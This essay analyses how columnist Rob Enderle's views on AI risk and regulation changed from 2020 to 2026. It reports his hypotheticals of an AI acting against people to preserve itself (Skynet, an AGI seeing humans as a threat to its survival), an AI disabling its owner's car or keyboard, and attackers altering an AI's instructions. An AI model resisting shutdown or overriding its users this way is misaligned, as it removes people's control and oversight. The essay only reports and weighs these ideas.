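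Enderle's ties matter more for his judgments of character, which readers can't easily check, than for his arguments. The case for testing an AI before it runs a power grid is equally good whoever makes it. He calls Smith one of the few technology leaders who think strategically, and besides Microsoft, the company he singles out for putting people first is IBM, his former employer and also a client. His ties may also help explain why he overlooked Microsoft's commercial interest, though a short column leaves out many things.

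### What became of the five proposals

By late 2026, governments and companies had put parts of the plan into practice, but its central proposal, to license advanced models, had not been enacted in the United States. The MONITOR Act would require such licenses but had not become law. The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of powerful models but does not require them to get a license first.

NIST's framework was still voluntary, but government testing had expanded by agreement. The Garrison Center's *AI Regulation* recounts that in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would submit models for evaluation before release. No federal law required safety brakes on AI that controls infrastructure. The EU Act requires human oversight of many such systems, but those duties had not yet taken effect.

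Transparency had advanced furthest. Microsoft was publishing the reports it had promised, and ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives company policies, has a copy of the 2025 report. The EU Act's transparency rules had also begun to apply. Partnerships between companies and governments had grown in number, but most had no legal force. The most prominent was the White House accord, which Microsoft did not sign.

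## Enderle's views before and after the spread of generative AI

The risks Enderle wrote about changed a good deal as generative AI spread, but there is much less evidence that he changed his mind about government regulation. He endorsed binding rules for AI in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's public release. However, he had already warned before ChatGPT appeared that AI could turn against humanity, and his later warnings seldom mention the law.

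### What he wrote before ChatGPT

AI was already one of Enderle's main subjects in 2020. Datamation's archive lists twelve of his columns from July 9 to September 25 of that year, and eight have "AI" in the title. Another page of the archive lists twelve from the summer of 2021, seven with "AI" in the title. Many are about products, such as Nvidia's chips or IBM's Watson at the US Open tennis tournament. One from August 7, 2020 has a more skeptical title, "Why AI Is Overhyped?" None of the 24 titles mentions regulation.

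In March 2021, Enderle and Hibbard (2021) gave a webcast called *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* for SNIA, a data storage industry association. The slides list six topics, including "Legal and Technology Standards" and how AI could make things worse, but they don't record either speaker's views. Enderle does not appear to have commented publicly on Elon Musk's calls for AI regulation, which go back to 2014.

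That August, Enderle (2021) published his first long warning of the period, *Rethinking Our AI Priorities in the Face of a More Dangerous World*. He wrote that AI could lead to a better future or to an apocalypse, and that he was increasingly worried about the apocalypse. He thought AI funding was going into weapons, selling people things they don't need, and replacing workers, mostly in call centers and sales. He wanted AI used instead to fight fires, tailor lessons to each student and flag false information.

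In that column, Enderle proposed that developers build different things, but he didn't say who should make them do it. For weapons it would have to be governments, since they are the customers, so he was in effect asking governments to spend their money differently, not to regulate. He also suggested using AI to "identify and isolate" people who spread false information, without saying who would decide what was false. One of his examples of a defense against weaponized AI, Shield AI, is a poor one, because the company of that name makes autonomous military drones.

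In September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT's release, Enderle turned to generative AI in *Do We Need to Redefine Ethics for AI?*, a column for the trade site BigDATAwire, then called Datanami (Enderle, 2022). The column discusses recent controversies over an artist who had won a contest with a picture made using AI and students who were using AI to write papers. It compares the complaints to old arguments for banning calculators from schools, then makes an argument about jobs.

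Enderle argued that AI that replaces a worker is easier to build than AI that assists one. A replacement only has to copy what the worker does, while an assistant must also deal with people, who differ in their language, skills and interests. He said schools and contest judges add to the problem by treating help from AI as cheating, a complaint nobody makes about a machine that does the whole job. He also cited Intel tests in which controls for a human driver made people in self-driving cars more anxious, because they didn't know when they might have to take over. He feared that all this would push the market toward replacing people, even though companies such as IBM were promoting AI as an assistant.

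His remedy was to train people to work with AI and to persuade others to accept the results. This helps only as long as a person with an AI does better work than the AI alone. Enderle says that companies will choose machines when machines produce higher quality, and once that happens, training won't save the job. He doesn't discuss the remedies left at that point, such as unemployment benefits or taxes on the companies that gain, which are mostly up to governments.

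A month later he was even more worried. *3 Missing Strategic Opportunities for AI* (Enderle, 2022) listed mass unemployment, fraud, malware and weapons as dangers, and saw "a significant risk that future AIs will be hostile to humanity". He thought the best protection was to design AI to help people. Such AI could steer children toward careers they would enjoy, warn couples who are badly matched, and stop people from doing something they would regret, if necessary by disconnecting the keyboard or disabling the car.

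Enderle didn't raise the obvious legal question about an AI that can disable its owner's car when the owner might be driving away from danger. He saw a risk to humanity and doubted that developers would change their priorities "any time soon", but he didn't ask for them to be forced to change.

Enderle brought up regulation in two other columns before ChatGPT's release. In 2019 he criticized regulation's effect on facial recognition but still wanted regulators to stay involved, and in August 2022 he recommended outside ethics boards, partly to avoid government intervention. He therefore did not oppose all regulation before generative AI spread, but he had no program for it.

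### Generative AI in 2023

Enderle's first warning about generative AI after ChatGPT was milder than his earlier ones. In *3 Big Generative AI Problems Yet To Be Addressed*, published by TechNewsWorld in the spring of 2023, he expected the technology to change most things and discussed three risks, none of which was the end of humanity.

Enderle argued that if everyone used generative AI through the cloud, the load on data centers would make the cost and delays unsustainable, so phones and PCs would have to do part of the computing. He credited the chipmaker Qualcomm with working on this but expected its efforts to come too late.

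Another was security, where he drew on his time as an auditor and competitive analyst. Someone who knows how many cars are usually in a company's parking lot can estimate how many people work there. A language model with enough data makes such inferences possible on a much larger scale, and Enderle thought employers would use it to find whistleblowers and disloyal staff. The best defense he could think of was to spread false information about oneself, which he admitted could also mislead the AI systems the defender relies on. He doesn't mention privacy law or legal protection for whistleblowers, which would address the problem without spreading more falsehoods.

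He also worried about trust between people. He expected a digital double that attends job interviews or answers dating app messages to be more patient and charming than its owner, so people who met the owner later would be disappointed. He suggested that owners learn to behave like their doubles or use them with friends and co-workers too, but he doubted that anyone would do either.

In the same column, Enderle called it foolish to suggest pausing the technology, because a pause "would be impossible now". He doesn't name anyone, but that March Musk and many AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. The letter also asked governments to step in if developers couldn't arrange a pause quickly. Enderle's objection was to feasibility, so he could consistently reject a pause and support other rules. Within weeks he was praising Microsoft's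 plan for AI laws.

Enderle gives government no role in one column and wants it to make binding rules in the other, but the two appeared so close together that he is unlikely to have changed his mind between them. He seems to bring up regulation when his subject calls for it, so any column that leaves it out is weak evidence that he opposed it.

Copyright was the other dispute of that year. In the summer of 2023, TechNewsWorld listed a column on whether human learning would also infringe copyright if training an AI on large datasets did. The listing names no author, so the argument may not be Enderle's. He did write a column about the lawsuit the *New York Times* filed against Microsoft and OpenAI that December. According to his *Contributor* page at TDWI, a training and research organization for people who work with data, he advised buyers to choose AI from vendors that guarantee buyers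 won't be responsible for legal claims over its training data.

This is sensible advice for a buyer, but it only moves the cost of a lost case from the customer to the vendor. It doesn't settle whether the training was lawful or whether writers should be paid. In May 2023 Enderle had wanted the law to specify in advance who was responsible for an AI's mistakes, whereas here he was telling customers how to protect themselves by contract while the courts were still deciding.

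### Jobs and failed projects in 2024

In spring 2024 Enderle returned to the subject of unemployment in the TechNewsWorld article *Human-Centered AI and How To Prevent Widespread Future Unemployment*. He described Manhattan 2, a project of the firm FutureLab named after the Manhattan Project, which aims to have companies deploy AI in ways that leave people with productive lives. Enderle wrote that "the path we are on currently" would instead leave them "homeless and unemployable". He also described Level Ex, a company that uses video game technology to train employees for new jobs within hours.

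Both remedies depend on companies. Fast retraining would help a call center worker only if another job existed and an AI couldn't learn it just as quickly. In his previous column on TechNewsWorld's list, Enderle praised the federal rule on emergency braking and argued that carmakers left to themselves would be too slow to protect people, but he didn't apply the same reasoning to employers.

Much of his other writing from this time is about companies that buy AI and get little from it. In BigDATAwire's listing of his columns, one cites a historical failure rate of around 85% for AI projects. Another, titled "Why the Current Approach for AI Is Excessively Dangerous", opens by complaining that Microsoft and others concentrate on productivity because its benefits are easy to measure. In a related column for TDWI, Enderle argued that AI should help people make better decisions instead of speeding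 up the effects of bad ones. A company that makes poor decisions faster mainly hurts itself and its customers, and the remedy is for its managers to think harder before they buy.

### Stargate, and the columns of 2026

The fear of hostile AI came back in January 2025, when OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate, a plan to build enormous data centers in the United States. In TechNewsWorld's *The Stargate Project*, Enderle compared it to Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films that attacks humanity to keep people from shutting it down. He expected Stargate to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

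He thought such a system could be "God-like", able to predict equipment failures and speed up medical research by decades. He also described five ways it could do harm:

- It could destroy jobs. If AI doubles the productivity of a ten-person team and the work stays the same, the company needs only five of them.
- It could follow shortsighted or conflicting orders. Enderle's comparison is a cut in Los Angeles firefighting funds, which he thought made sense for the budget but contributed to the loss of homes and lives.
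- It could make things up, or mistake a simulation for a real attack.
- Attackers could steal its secrets or change its instructions.
- It could decide that people were a threat to its survival.

Enderle wrote that getting this wrong "could end us", and he doubted that people would get it right, since they seldom build very complex things correctly the first time. He proposed putting IBM, his former employer and client, in charge because of its long experience with AI and with large, secure projects. Even if IBM was the best-qualified company, his proposal would have done far too little about the danger he described. Only Stargate's owners could have appointed IBM, and doing so would not have restrained other companies trying to build AGI. IBM would also have had no outside check, though in 2023 Enderle had wanted one for AI that controls a power grid.

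By 2026 he was writing mostly about competition between companies. The title of his TechSpective column on Anthropic and the publishing business calls the "death of the middleman" a certainty. Another column, on Google's Gemini, is about a threat to Microsoft. A third warns that people are the weakest point in computer security and recommends a training product from Wizer. These columns present AI as a danger to particular businesses, which can respond by adapting or buying something.

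### Particular laws and orders

Enderle does not appear to have taken a public position on the EU AI Act, on Biden's or Trump's executive orders on AI, or on any state's AI law. BigDATAwire links to an article about the EU Act among the related items under his September 2022 column, but the link is not part of what he wrote.

### What changed

The table compares the remedies in his main columns on AI risk.

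| Date | Main harms | Remedy | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Weapons, job losses, false information | Different priorities for AI | Developers and those who fund them |
| September 2022 | Job losses | Training people to work with AI | Mainly employers and schools |
| October 2022 | Hostile AI, unemployment, fraud | AI designed to help people | Developers |
| Spring 2023 | Overloaded data centers, exposed secrets, lost trust | Computing on personal devices; decoy information | Vendors and users |
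| May 2023 | Catastrophe, disputes over responsibility | Testing, human oversight, a legal framework | Government, with guidance from industry |
| Early 2024 | Copyright claims | Guarantees from vendors | Buyers |
| Spring 2024 | Unemployment | Human-centered deployment, retraining | Companies |
| January 2025 | Hostile AI, attacks, job losses | IBM in charge | Stargate's owners |

Enderle may have written about AI risk more often after 2022, but he did not take up the subject suddenly. Two of his gloomiest columns came out in the ten weeks before ChatGPT's release. All eight of his columns on TDWI's page are about AI, which may reflect TDWI's readership as much as his own interests.

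The risks he described changed more. Job losses came up throughout the period, and the fear of hostile AI appeared in both 2022 and 2025. But autonomous weapons and false information, prominent in 2021, gave way to practical problems with generative AI, such as invented answers, copyright claims and failed projects. Most of these were problems for companies buying the technology, which made up a large part of his audience.

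It is harder to establish that Enderle changed his mind about what he wanted from government. The best evidence is that in August 2022 he hoped ethics boards would keep government out, but in May 2023 he wanted government to set binding requirements. ChatGPT came out between the two, and it may have persuaded him that voluntary measures weren't enough. But he had already accepted a role for regulators in 2019, and in May 2023 he was responding to a plan from a company he admired, which had itself asked for regulation. If generative AI had made him a convinced supporter of AI laws, the Stargate column would have been the natural place to call for one, but he asked for IBM to be involved instead.
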